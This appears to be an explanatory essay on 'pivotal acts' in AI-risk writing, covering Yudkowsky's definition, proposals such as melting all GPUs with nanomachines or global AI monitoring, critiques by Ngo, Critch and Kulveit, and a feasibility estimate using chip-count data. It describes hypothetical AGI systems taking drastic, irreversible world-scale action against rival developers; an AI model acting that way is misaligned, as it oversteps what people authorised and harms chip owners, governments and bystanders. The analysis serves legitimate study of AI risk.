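# Proposed Pivotal Acts and Their Feasibility

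## What is a pivotal act, and which examples have been proposed?

In writing on AI risk, a pivotal act is a single large action that would stop anyone from building an AI that destroys the world. Most writers imagine the developers of the first very powerful AI using it to carry out the act. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who explained it in 2015 on the reference site Arbital. He later gave the best-known example, an AI that releases tiny machines to melt every graphics chip on Earth.

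Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual work. An aligned AI reliably does what its operators intend, without causing harms they never asked for. Developers train and run large AI models on AI chips, which include GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many simple calculations at the same time) and similar processors. Compute is the amount of calculation a developer has or uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. People can count, guard or destroy chips, but nobody can take back a better training method once researchers have published it.

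Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that an AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a later edition of the same text, opens with a summary of the reasons. Intelligence can serve nearly any goal, so an intelligent machine won't necessarily be kind. Engineers do not know how to give a machine smarter than themselves the right goal. Whatever goal it ends up with, such a machine can pursue it better with more resources and with humans out of its way. These claims are open to dispute, and anyone who rejects them will see little need for a pivotal act.

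Suppose, though, that it is right, and that one careful group nevertheless builds a safe AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky estimates that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five more could do so, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing their algorithms. Progressively weaker groups, with smaller shares of the world's computing power, would follow. If the strongest developers all hold back, they only delay the point at which someone can destroy the world. If the careful group uses its AGI only for harmless work, it doesn't stop the others. So somebody has to use the first AGI to stop them while very few people have one.

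In Ngo and Yudkowsky, the transcript of an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky put that "while" at three months to two years in the best case. This figure and the figure of five rival developers are his judgements, and he doesn't derive them from anything. The argument doesn't depend on their exact values, only on dangerous AI spreading faster than the knowledge of how to make it safe. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* also derives the pivotal act from the spread of the technology only "if it makes sense to try to build" such systems at all in that situation, so someone who accepts every premise may conclude that nobody should build them.

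### The definition and its guard

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines the term as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The word "positive" was added on 16 November 2021, when an editor rewrote the page with Yudkowsky's consent. Before then, Yudkowsky used "pivotal" for any event that changed the world's prospects for better or worse, including an AI taking over the universe. This caused much confusion, because destroying the world looks far easier than saving it, and so estimates of how hard pivotal acts tend to be varied widely depending on whether catastrophes counted. Bad events of that size are now called "existential catastrophes", and "astronomically significant events" covers both kinds. Anything written before the change may use the old sense.

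Yudkowsky also calls the term "guarded". According to the companion article *Guarded definition*, someone who expects pressure to stretch a concept reserves a word for its narrow core, and stretching that word anyway is "an unusually strong discourtesy". The pressure he had in mind comes partly from money. If a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety", applicants will be tempted to write papers they know they can finish, such as one on unemployed truck drivers, and then argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth damages relations between countries, and poor relations make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but the paper adds only a little to a large pool of good things with many other inputs, while a pivotal act has to change the outcome more or less by itself.

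His other test case is an AI sealed off so thoroughly that it can only output machine-checkable proofs of theorems that its operators picked in advance. It would advance mathematics, and alignment research uses mathematics, yet the world would be in the same danger as before. (If somebody found a theorem whose proof would save the world, Yudkowsky told Ngo, that line of research would at once trump everything else.)

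Arbital illustrates the threshold with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, AIs far beyond any human. A red ace is a good outcome, a black ace is the end of the world, and dealing continues until an ace turns up. A card that raises the share of red aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal, though the game continues. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal, and a card that slows the dealing by 1% is neither. Yudkowsky does not say exactly where the line falls between a gain of one percentage point and a gain of 80, but it probably does not matter much for proposals as drastic as the ones below.

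People soon used the term loosely anyway. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, Raemon (2022) recalled that he had heard almost nobody use it before 2020 and that it took off when MIRI released its 2021 conversations. The index in LessWrong's *Pivotal Acts* dates the dialogue with Ngo to 15 November 2021, one day before the definition was rewritten. Raemon thought most people had picked the word up from context without ever reading the article, and now applied it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. Such a delay qualifies only if it is long enough for somebody to put it to decisive use.

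Some readers objected to the concept itself. One, whose name is missing from the stored copy of the thread, argued that it splits a continuous range of actions in two and sends people looking for heroic deeds, which seldom make complex systems safe. Engineers make a nuclear power station safe with many layers of defence, each of which catches some failures. A squad that stormed the control room at Chernobyl in time would have prevented the disaster, but nobody would design for safety that way. The same commenter challenged others to name one pivotal act in the past three billion years. The reply was that AGI is new, that rules of thumb about complex systems can fail without warning in exceptional cases, and that no smooth process leads from 2022 to a good future unless someone deliberately does something large. General arguments about complexity could not settle the disagreement, which depends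 on whether ordinary pressures, such as customers wanting AI that does as they ask, push developers towards safety quickly enough. The commenter who believed in those pressures conceded that they might not be enough.

Another reader gave up on the Arbital article partway through, irritated that it claimed to say what "AI alignment researchers" mean by the term when, the reader guessed, these were about half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. The complaint has some merit. The definition describes how a small group wanted to use the term, and even that group has not used it consistently. *AGI Ruin* defines a pivotal act more narrowly than Arbital does, as one that prevents other people from building an AGI that destroys the world. (MIRI's edition of the essay mostly calls it a "pivotal use".) An act that only multiplies the chances of success would meet Arbital's older definition but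 not this one. The narrower definition suits the question of whether a proposal would work because it names a result that one can check for: the end of the acute risk period, during which some group could build an AI that kills everyone and nothing reliably prevents it.

### What Arbital counts

Arbital lists four potential pivotal acts. One is enhancing human intelligence so much that the best enhanced people are clearly smarter than the smartest people alive now. The other three use a limited AGI, which is built to perform particular tasks rather than to run the world. It could upload human beings (copy their minds into computers) and run them at speeds closer to an AI's, prevent the origin of all hostile superintelligences, or design nanotechnology that gives its operators a direct route to one of the other acts. Ideally, Yudkowsky writes, the prevention of hostile superintelligences would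 be temporary and cause only an acceptable amount of collateral damage.

Eliezer Yudkowsky does not count curing cancer as a pivotal act, commenting "good for you, but it didn't resolve the alignment problem". He also excludes proving the Riemann Hypothesis, making a billion dollars on the stock market, and developing an expensive treatment that adds the equivalent of five IQ points but doesn't work reliably on people who are already very smart.

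Yudkowsky treats two cases as borderline: a widely used gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120, and a unified world government with a powerful system for monitoring dangerous technologies. He doesn't explain why the world government is borderline. Perhaps it is because such a government could stop AGI projects, but whether it did would depend on who ran it.

### The proposals

The most widely quoted example is melting GPUs. In September 2021, Yudkowsky described it to Ngo as building self-replicating, molecular-scale machines, releasing them into the open air, and using them only to melt all GPUs. In June 2022 he rephrased it as "burn all GPUs". He has never advocated doing this, and he chose the example to show how much power a pivotal act would take.

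Attacks on chip production would target the factories, called fabs, which are far fewer than the chips. In a November 2021 forum discussion, a commenter asked whether a nuclear strike on every fab in the world would be pivotal. The reply was no, because people would rebuild the fabs within a generation, or algorithms would improve until the surviving chips were enough. The commenter answered that if AI were going to kill everyone within two years, a ten-year delay would seem pivotal.

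The proposal for global monitoring derives from Arbital's borderline case. In the version worth examining, AI systems would look for AGI projects everywhere and have them stopped. Many people find this the least alarming of the forceful options because it destroys nothing at the outset, but the monitoring would have to continue for as long as the danger does.

Whole brain emulation means simulating a particular brain in enough detail that the simulation thinks as that person does. On Arbital, Yudkowsky imagines a limited AI that builds the scanners and computers its operators need to upload about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate, a century of thought takes less than four days. The researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem, and they might fail. This is the example that counts as a pivotal act under Arbital's definition but would not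 count under the one in *AGI Ruin* until the researchers succeeded.

The idea of using persuasion or treaty brokering as a pivotal act has no single author. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky dismisses a weak version in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's forthcoming language model, improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. Forum commenters have suggested stronger versions, including propaganda on a scale that only an AGI could manage, and an aligned AI that uses honest means to persuade the world to abandon the AI race. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that humanity needs a large change of course, but objects to getting all of it from one act by one person, institution or AI system. A treaty among many governments is closer to what he wants, even if an AI helped to draft it.

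In the 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested having the AI make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than nanotechnology because, in his view, an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo replied that an AI that mainly solves intellectual problems may be much less inclined to pursue aims in the world. Their disagreement is also relevant to emulation, whose purpose is to have human minds do the alignment research.

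### Five questions for every proposal

1. What does the act require technically? Yudkowsky's own reasoning sets a trap here. If people could carry out a pivotal act without superhuman AI, they could do it now, and he knows of no such act; if it takes superhuman AI, it brings with it the dangers of building one.

2. How hard is it to align the AI that performs it? The standard is lower than one might think. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that he would accept an AGI that carried out the task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. But a system can also be safe because it is useless: Arbital offers the example of a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hope is for a task that is large enough to matter and still narrow enough that the AI can leave most dangerous subjects alone.

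3. What does it damage? Chips that train AI also do other work, and an attack on them or on their makers would hit people who have nothing to do with AGI.

4. Who would resist? Owners of chips and rival developers have obvious reasons to. So do governments, and one commenter in 2021 expected the nearest authority to arrest the team and seize its AGI as soon as the act took place.

5. What must continue afterwards? A world without GPUs still contains people who know how to make them.

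## Why did alignment writers choose deliberately extreme examples?

In point 6 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky explains why he uses burning all GPUs as his example. He thinks every act large enough to stop other people's AGI projects is outside the Overton window, the range of publicly acceptable proposals, and he expects them all to stay there. Since any act he names will outrage somebody, he names one that he can truthfully say he doesn't want. When people ask how he dares propose it, he can answer that he isn't proposing it, and that "it's just a mild overestimate for the rough power level" somebody would need.

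His objection to burning all GPUs is practical. The machines would have to search for GPUs all over the open world, which he considers needlessly difficult to align, and he believes a smaller act would be enough. He adds in a parenthesis that if burning all GPUs were not an overestimate of what is needed, it would be the smallest act that works and therefore the correct one, and he could not honestly disown it.

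Yudkowsky also uses the example to test proposals for aligning AI. He asks how anyone would use a given method to align a system that could shut down all the GPUs in the world. Many clever-sounding proposals, he writes, fail this test. Either the method applies only to systems too weak for the task, or the system is strong enough but the method no longer makes it easy to align. To burn GPUs with tiny machines, a system must be able and authorised to build nanotechnology, so it is already working in a dangerous field at a dangerous level of ability. He expects the same of any realistic act that would stop half a dozen rival developers, and he thinks no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to work.

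Yudkowsky had been using the example for some time by then, and his description of it varied. In his September 2021 conversation with Ngo, he said that melting all GPUs seemed to be at about the right level of power, and that the act he really had in mind was "more alignable". In a forum comment that year, he called it an unrealistic pivotal act and said that this was why he talked about it. He wrote that the alignment problem it posed was "relatively huger than the least difficult pivotal act I can currently see". He did not describe it as an overestimate of the power required until *AGI Ruin*.

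The change in wording deserves limited weight, because Yudkowsky asks readers of the 2021 transcript not to present anything in it as his main argument, since what he says depends heavily on what the other person doubts. But an act can be easier to align without needing a less powerful AI. It might take as much intelligence as melting GPUs, for instance, but let the AI do all its work inside one laboratory. In 2021 Yudkowsky claimed only that his preferred act was easier to align. The claim that it also needs less power came later, and the test of alignment proposals depends on that claim.

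### The example in debate

In the 2021 conversation, Ngo gave theorem-proving as a clear example of something an AI might do far better than humans without pursuing goals of its own. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He imagined aliens who promised to hand over an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famously hard problem in number theory. People could then, he said, try to build a system that found the proof by memorising enormous numbers of shallow mathematical patterns, without understanding mathematics as deeply as humans do. He wasn't sure this would work, but his model of intelligence didn't rule it out. The problem was that no one was actually offering an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a proof.

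The same thing happened with Ngo's other suggestions. Ngo imagined a scientific AI that learns mostly from files of results, such as particle collider data. Yudkowsky agreed that analysing data from a collider the AI had neither built nor run would be meaningfully less dangerous than doing active science, but said he could see no pivotal act of that kind. Ngo then imagined an AI that reasons well for a few hours or days but forgets what it is doing after a week. Yudkowsky considered limiting an AI's attention span an obvious precaution, and said the discussion kept returning to one question: "But what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?"

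Ngo expected that people would first use the systems he described to create great wealth and advance science, and that by then the world would take AGI much more seriously. He added that his ideas about pivotal acts were not very specific and that he was unsure how the geopolitics would go. So even if he was right about the safety of all these systems, he had not answered Yudkowsky's question. The extreme example is legitimate here, because a safe AI that changes nothing does not reduce the danger. But the question is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that one large act must end the danger, and Ngo was describing a world that might deal with it in some other way.

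In a later conversation, published as a transcript in 2022, Ngo and Yudkowsky used inventing nanotechnology as their test case. Ngo asked which mental steps it would require. Yudkowsky listed some: discarding the generalisations behind earlier answers, inventing new ways to represent a question, working out which questions to ask and planning how to answer them. The AI would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where developers could not feasibly simulate a billion training examples. He deliberately kept the list general, hoping it would be useless to anyone building AI. He asked why a system that could do all that would not also notice that the world contains humans.

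Ngo said that walking through the steps made Yudkowsky's position "feel more compelling", though he wondered how much of this came from a vague intuition that intelligence is magic. But thinking about nanotechnology had also made him expect AGI to arrive later, giving people more time to do interesting things with narrow AI first.

Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated, thought two disagreements remained. The first was whether AI systems become dangerous quickly once they acquire some deep, general kind of intelligence. The second was how easily people could end the acute risk period through politics or harmless AI alone. He guessed that progress on this would have to wait until Ngo had worked out his ideas about governance. The GPU example cannot settle the second disagreement, because anyone who uses it as a test has already taken Yudkowsky's side.

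### How much an overestimate can prove

If burning all GPUs is sufficient, then the smallest sufficient act takes no more power than burning all GPUs does. An alignment method that remains safe at that level of power is therefore good enough. A method that is safe only up to some lower limit fails Yudkowsky's test, but it might still be adequate, because the smallest sufficient act might take less power than that limit.

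The argument therefore depends on the word "mild". If *m* is close to *g*, nearly every method that fails the test really is inadequate. If *m* is far below *g*, Yudkowsky may be dismissing methods that would work. Readers would need to see the smaller act to find out, and he has not published it. In 2021 a commenter asked him whether he planned to write about it in some deniable way or whether people should ask him privately. He had already told Ngo that it too was outside the Overton window. That is presumably why he doesn't name it, since he could not disown an act he actually favours. His silence may be sensible, but it means readers have to trust him about the size of the gap.

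Yudkowsky asked for similar trust in the second conversation with Ngo. He argued that learning any specific facts about how AGI will work would predictably change Ngo's mind in one direction. He would not supply those facts, because he said that sharing a true theory of how to build AGI would be a disservice to the world and a false one would prove nothing. Ngo replied that specifics had moved him the other way. He had found Yudkowsky's argument about the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans fairly convincing until he studied the details. Details could also change how the hidden act looks, by showing that it takes nearly as much power as burning GPUs, takes far less, or wouldn't work.

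Other people have named candidates. One commenter, apparently Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, suggested using AGI to build fast emulations of human brains. Thousands of emulated copies of the best thinkers could then watch AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. The suggestion came up in a discussion of acts less destructive and easier to align than melting GPUs. Readers can examine this proposal, though nothing shows that it is the act Yudkowsky has in mind.

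*g* may also not be an upper limit. If someone burned every GPU and then stopped, people could make more. When a commenter raised obstacles of this sort in 2021, Yudkowsky specified machines that would melt all the GPU farms and prevent anyone from building a new system with more than one networked GPU until somebody chose to lift the ban. That would suffice almost by definition, but it amounts to permanent enforcement over the whole world, which is much more than "burn all GPUs" suggests.

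If no pivotal act smaller than burning GPUs existed, Yudkowsky could no longer disown the example on the terms of his own parenthetical remark. The example would become a more accurate test of alignment methods, because a method that could not support an act of that size would not be enough for any pivotal act. It would also still give a sense of scale, since it describes a world in which nobody can train a dangerous AI, and better arguments on Twitter would clearly not bring that about. But it would not show that burning GPUs is possible, or that anybody could trust an AI to do it. If the smallest sufficient act were that large, a reader might reasonably conclude that nobody should build the AGI.

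A test based on machine power also leaves out politics. One commenter in the 2021 thread wrote that he had not realised Yudkowsky's idea of a pivotal act had a significant political component. He worried that somebody might solve alignment by a miracle while nobody had worked on the political problem. Yudkowsky agreed that he did not see how a team could realistically get into a position to melt GPUs, even with alignment solved. Still, he found it easier to imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore than to see how anyone would safely align the AI.

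### Will readers take the example for a plan?

Two months before *AGI Ruin*, Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022) described people at rationalist and effective altruist events who talked in much this way. They would say that some AI lab should melt all the chip fabs as soon as it had AGI, but when Critch pressed them, they would say they didn't mean it. Some were presumably exaggerating to liven up the conversation. But Critch had also met at least a dozen people who did mean it and thought AGI labs should shut down other labs by force because otherwise it would not get done. He wrote the essay partly to discourage the ambiguous joking, which could badly frighten anyone who didn't realise the speaker was exaggerating.

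Critch is mainly concerned with the harm such intentions do before anyone acts on them. If a lab means to destroy its rivals' hardware, the rivals have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, which gives them reason to race to get AGI first. The lab must also hire people who are willing to do drastic things to other companies. Its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them might slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on the lab.

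After *AGI Ruin* appeared, Critch wrote in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that he was not sure whether Yudkowsky meant AGI developers to plan on burning other people's GPUs, but that "it could certainly be read that way". Yudkowsky had explicitly denied it, but he disowned only the burning of GPUs. He still thinks the first developers of AGI must stop everybody else, so a rival lab that read him carefully would have little reason to relax. His 2021 comment is even less reassuring. In it he describes the people who object as "children", to whom he gets to explain the comforting reasons why nobody would do this particular thing, without telling them what he would do instead.

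Some readers defended the people Critch criticised. One wrote that they had not committed a fallacy but were more pessimistic than Critch about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. A comment in the same thread conceded to Critch that urging drastic action on labs over which one has little influence may do harm without giving anyone something they can act on.

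Yudkowsky replied by attacking Critch's alternative. Critch had also offered an illustration, an "AI immune system" made up of a much more secure internet and a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. He preferred to have many states and companies build it piece by piece, and he set aside the question of whether it would be enough. Yudkowsky asked who would run the world dictatorship that operated the devices, how it would monitor every computer, and what violence it would use against countries that refused. He explained that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about these things being scary, adding, "It's easy for things to sound less scary when they're vague". Another commenter thought such pulse devices would still need chemical warheads. In that case, a false alarm would launch a missile, and if the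 system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia, it would have to fire into another country.

Yudkowsky's criticism of the immune system proposal is fair, since the proposal sounded much less gentle once people began to fill in the details. But Critch's objection still holds, because readers can mistake a frightening example for a plan even when the alternatives are also frightening. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky chose the example because he could disown it, while in his reply to Critch he says he chose it for its frankness. Both may be true, because he is frank about the size of the act but doesn't say which act he means. However, he told Critch that nobody can tell whether a proposal is less scary until its author makes it less vague, and this also applies to his own preferred act.

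### A tidy problem that may be harder

Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, has a more general objection that would apply even to an example its author meant seriously. He was probably the critic who compared AI safety with nuclear safety in the discussion under *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, and Bensinger probably answered him, but surviving copies of the thread omit their names.

Kulveit calls the pivotal act a "wrong-way reduction", the writer Chapman's term for replacing a messy, ambiguous problem with a neat one that is harder to solve. Reducing the risk from AI is a messy problem, and Kulveit thinks people escape the mess by brainstorming crisp stories, such as nanobots that destroy GPUs. The neat problem is harder because one act has to provide nearly all the safety.

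Kulveit also thinks that the habit of sorting things into two categories spreads. People who have divided acts into pivotal and non-pivotal go on to divide AI systems into strong ones, which can carry out pivotal acts, and weak ones, which can't. Then they decide that a tool for looking inside AI systems helps only with the weak ones. Eventually they treat most matters of degree as either-or. Yudkowsky's GPU test does this by sorting alignment methods into those that would work on a GPU-burning system and those that are useless. Kulveit was content for somebody to try this approach, but he expected it to fail and wanted many other people to try different ones.

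In Bensinger's view, the neat problem only seems harder, because describing an actual sequence of events makes its difficulty easier to see and feel. He accepted that people can become concrete too early, but thought that effective altruists had mostly made the opposite mistake of staying vague, which let them avoid planning, facing tradeoffs and considering unpleasant possibilities. He wrote that a vague plan may make its author feel more hopeful without giving any good reason for the hope.

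Which of them is right depends more on what can end the danger than on how people should choose examples. If many modest measures together could end it, demanding a single decisive act makes the task needlessly hard. If they could not, a vague plan only hides that they are not enough. In what looks like a continuation of the argument under Critch's June essay, Kulveit guessed that acts planned as pivotal acts had perhaps a 2–5% chance of being the solution, while Bensinger placed a large majority of humanity's hope in somebody carrying one out. With estimates so far apart, they unsurprisingly disagreed about the value of imagining such acts in detail.

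Bensinger's defence works better for proposals that people make in earnest than for the GPU example. Burning all GPUs is concrete, but because Yudkowsky doesn't recommend it, nobody has to decide whether its benefits would justify its harms, and the harms of the act he would recommend remain hidden. In the discussion of Critch's essay, Bensinger also complained that everyone focuses too much on what is inside the Overton window, and said that people should say what they really think even if it leads to harsh disagreement. By that standard, Yudkowsky should name the easier act he would recommend.

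### The turn to treaties

The people who made the example famous have since moved on to other work. MIRI (2025), in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. It then turned to raising the alarm, and in 2025 it concentrated on a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. According to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, a report on the book's argument, Yudkowsky now wants a binding worldwide shutdown and considers any lesser measure meaningless, including safety testing and research into how models work. MIRI researchers have also drafted an international agreement for such a shutdown.

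The GPU example is much less useful for arguing that governments should shut down AI development. Governments would not need an AGI to do this, so nobody has to ask whether an alignment method would work on a system that powerful. Yudkowsky also does not need a proposal he can disown, because he openly wants the shutdown and is trying to make it acceptable.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that restraint only buys time unless progress in both computer hardware and software halts completely across the whole Earth. A worldwide shutdown is an attempt to meet that condition. It is harder to reconcile with his earlier claim that he knew of no sufficient act that people could carry out without superhuman AI.

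In their later conversation, he granted that the great powers could keep an AGI locked up for seven years if governments controlled all the chips used for training. But he was talking about a hypothetical AGI that nobody was tempted to make more powerful and that had a clearly marked danger point. He may now think the politics is more manageable than he did then, or he may only have become more pessimistic about alignment.

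The example may also have a later version. *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a forum post written after OpenAI released GPT-5, credits Yudkowsky with the idea of subtly modifying all GPUs so that nobody can train AI on them. The post marks the wording as approximate, so it is weak evidence of what Yudkowsky said. The modified chips would presumably still work for other uses, but an AI would still have to reach every GPU on Earth. The post objects to both versions because they deal with the hardware and neglect the people and power structures behind it, so nothing stops people from building new GPUs.

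## What would it take to melt every GPU?

Suppose somebody already has the machines Yudkowsky described, which are too small to see and can copy themselves, drift through the air, sense their surroundings and heat what they touch. (Whether anyone could build them is a separate question.) The machines, or the AI directing them, would still have seven tasks, of which destroying the chips is the easiest: spread over the Earth, find the chips, tell them from other electronics, destroy them, spare people and infrastructure, watch for new chips, and stop on command.

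### How many AI chips exist, and where they are

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry. Because chips differ in speed, it counts them in H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

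Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales at about 12 million H100e by mid-2025 and roughly 20 million by the end of that year. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Li's analysis, this figure compares all chips sold up to the second quarter of 2025 with all those sold up to the second quarter of 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

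A rough check gives the same answer. Chipmakers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that quarterly sales of computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, they sold another 11 million in the first half of 2026, which brings the total to 31 million, and the total would have reached about 39 million by the end of September. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both calculations start from Epoch AI's sales data. Most of Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips span a factor of about two. The data cover dedicated AI chips from five designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) and do not subtract retired chips.

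Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the total. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, or the equivalent of roughly 1.16 million H100s according to Chip Briefing's *Weekly*.

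According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the AI compute that countries have acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The American share of new compute rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news article on the same data. The article adds that China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, about 18 per cent, because it relies more on slower models. Since the act has to melt each chip, China would be a larger part of the job than its share of computing power suggests. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that about a fifth of China's compute supply comes from Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad.

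### The energy to melt them

The silicon die in an H100, the slab that does the computing, has an area of 814 square millimetres. If it is as thick as a standard wafer, about 0.775 mm, its volume is 0.63 cubic centimetres. Silicon has a density of 2.33 grams per cubic centimetre, so the die weighs about 1.47 grams. Heating one gram of silicon from room temperature to its melting point of 1,414 °C takes about 1.3 kilojoules (kJ), and turning the hot solid into a liquid takes another 1.8 kJ. Therefore:

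- one die: 1.47 g × (1.3 + 1.8) kJ/g ≈ 4.6 kJ, about one dietary calorie;
- the mid-2026 stock: 31 million × 4.6 kJ ≈ 140 billion joules, or roughly 40 megawatt-hours.

Three or four American homes use that much electricity in a year. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power requirement of 15 million H100 equivalents at over 10 gigawatts. At that rate, the chips take less than seven seconds to draw enough electricity to melt their own silicon.

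No plausible correction to this estimate makes energy the obstacle. The estimate treats each H100e as one die, but Nvidia's newest chips contain two large dies and count as more than two H100e, while an older chip may count as a third of one. It also ignores wasted heat. A working chip turns 4.6 kJ of electricity into heat every seven seconds without melting, because its cooling system carries the heat away. But even if 99 per cent of the machines' heat were wasted, the total would be about 4 gigawatt-hours, which the chips consume in less than a quarter of an hour.

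To destroy a chip without destroying its surroundings, the machines would have to identify the processor in the equipment and apply the right amount of heat. Mistakes would show immediately, because either the chip would still work or the fire would spread to the rest of the building.

### Spreading out and searching

The machines would have to copy themselves enough times to cover the Earth's land, then stop. That land measures about 150 trillion square metres, so putting a thousand machines on every square metre takes 1.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> of them, which a single self-copying machine reaches after about 57 doublings. Ten doublings too many would produce about a thousand times as many machines as intended. The machines therefore need a reliable way to detect how many others are nearby and to distinguish which materials they may use to make copies. Some regions would keep their chips if there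 were too few copies, while too many would use up things they were never supposed to touch, and people would notice.

Laid side by side, 31 million dies of this size would cover about 2.5 hectares, or roughly one part in six billion of the Earth's land. Public data would narrow the search. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* uses satellite images and permit data to cover an estimated 44 per cent of global AI compute at just 86 sites, and a separate database lists over 500 GPU clusters. An AI capable of directing the machines could presumably extend these maps considerably.

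Melting every GPU would require finding chips that their owners have deliberately hidden. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. Trade records don't establish where such chips went. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways, by adjusting a list of alleged diversions and by adding up what brokers in China appear to resell. These methods give a rough total but don't locate each chip.

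Chips that nobody is hiding can also be hard to find. Epoch AI guesses that only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were running. The rest were somewhere between the supplier and a working data centre, drawing no power and giving off no heat that could reveal their location. To reach every GPU, the machines would have to enter warehouses, workshops, private houses and military bases.

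A missed chip would give no sign of itself until somebody used it, so the error rate matters a great deal. If the machines missed one per cent of the mid-2026 stock, about 310,000 H100e would survive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, and that a developer with a million H100e could run dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once. To leave the world with no more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2023, the machines could miss only about one chip in 300. The surviving chips would be less useful while scattered, but their owners could bring them together.

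### Telling a GPU from everything else

Read literally, "all GPUs" includes the ones in nearly every phone and laptop. Yudkowsky's ban on systems with more than one networked GPU is narrower, and in another comment he set a limit of four GPUs per cluster. The difference hardly matters to a thought experiment, but anyone actually giving the order would have to choose a number and define a cluster.

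Machines would need detailed knowledge to recognise even today's AI chips, since Epoch AI has catalogued over 180 models of AI accelerator. Compiling a list would be feasible, though, and machines that can inspect individual atoms should be able to match a chip to it. It is harder to tell what a chip is used for. On Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier laboratory and SpaceXAI together used the equivalent of about 6 million H100s in December 2025, well under half of the chips then running. Meta uses other chips to select posts and advertisements for its users. Those chips could later be used to train a language model, so machines that spared them because of their present use would leave usable AI chips behind.

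Small error rates would also do great damage, because other chips vastly outnumber AI chips. Suppose the machines inspect a trillion chips of all kinds, roughly what the industry ships in a year. If they wrongly destroy one in 10,000, they ruin 100 million chips, about three times the number of AI chips they are meant to destroy. An error rate of one in a million would still ruin a million chips. These errors would be far more noticeable than missed AI chips, because cars wouldn't start and hospital equipment would fail.

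A participant in the 2021 thread asked whether the plan was to destroy every computer capable of more than 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and how the swarm would know what a "computer" was. A computer has no sharp physical definition. Engineers have built them from silicon, gears, relays and light, and a human brain also computes in some sense. Some estimates put the brain near that threshold, which is presumably why the commenter added "except humans, of course".

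A speed limit would not work much better for ordinary chips. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so whether it breaks the limit depends on the number format the rule specifies. Peak speed is also an imperfect guide to what a chip can do. Li's analysis estimates that one Nvidia GB300 could serve eight times as many requests as an H200 when running AI agents, a much larger gap than the difference in their peak 8-bit speeds. The rest of the gap comes from memory and the connections between chips, which a designer could improve while staying below a speed limit.

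### Substitutes and evasion

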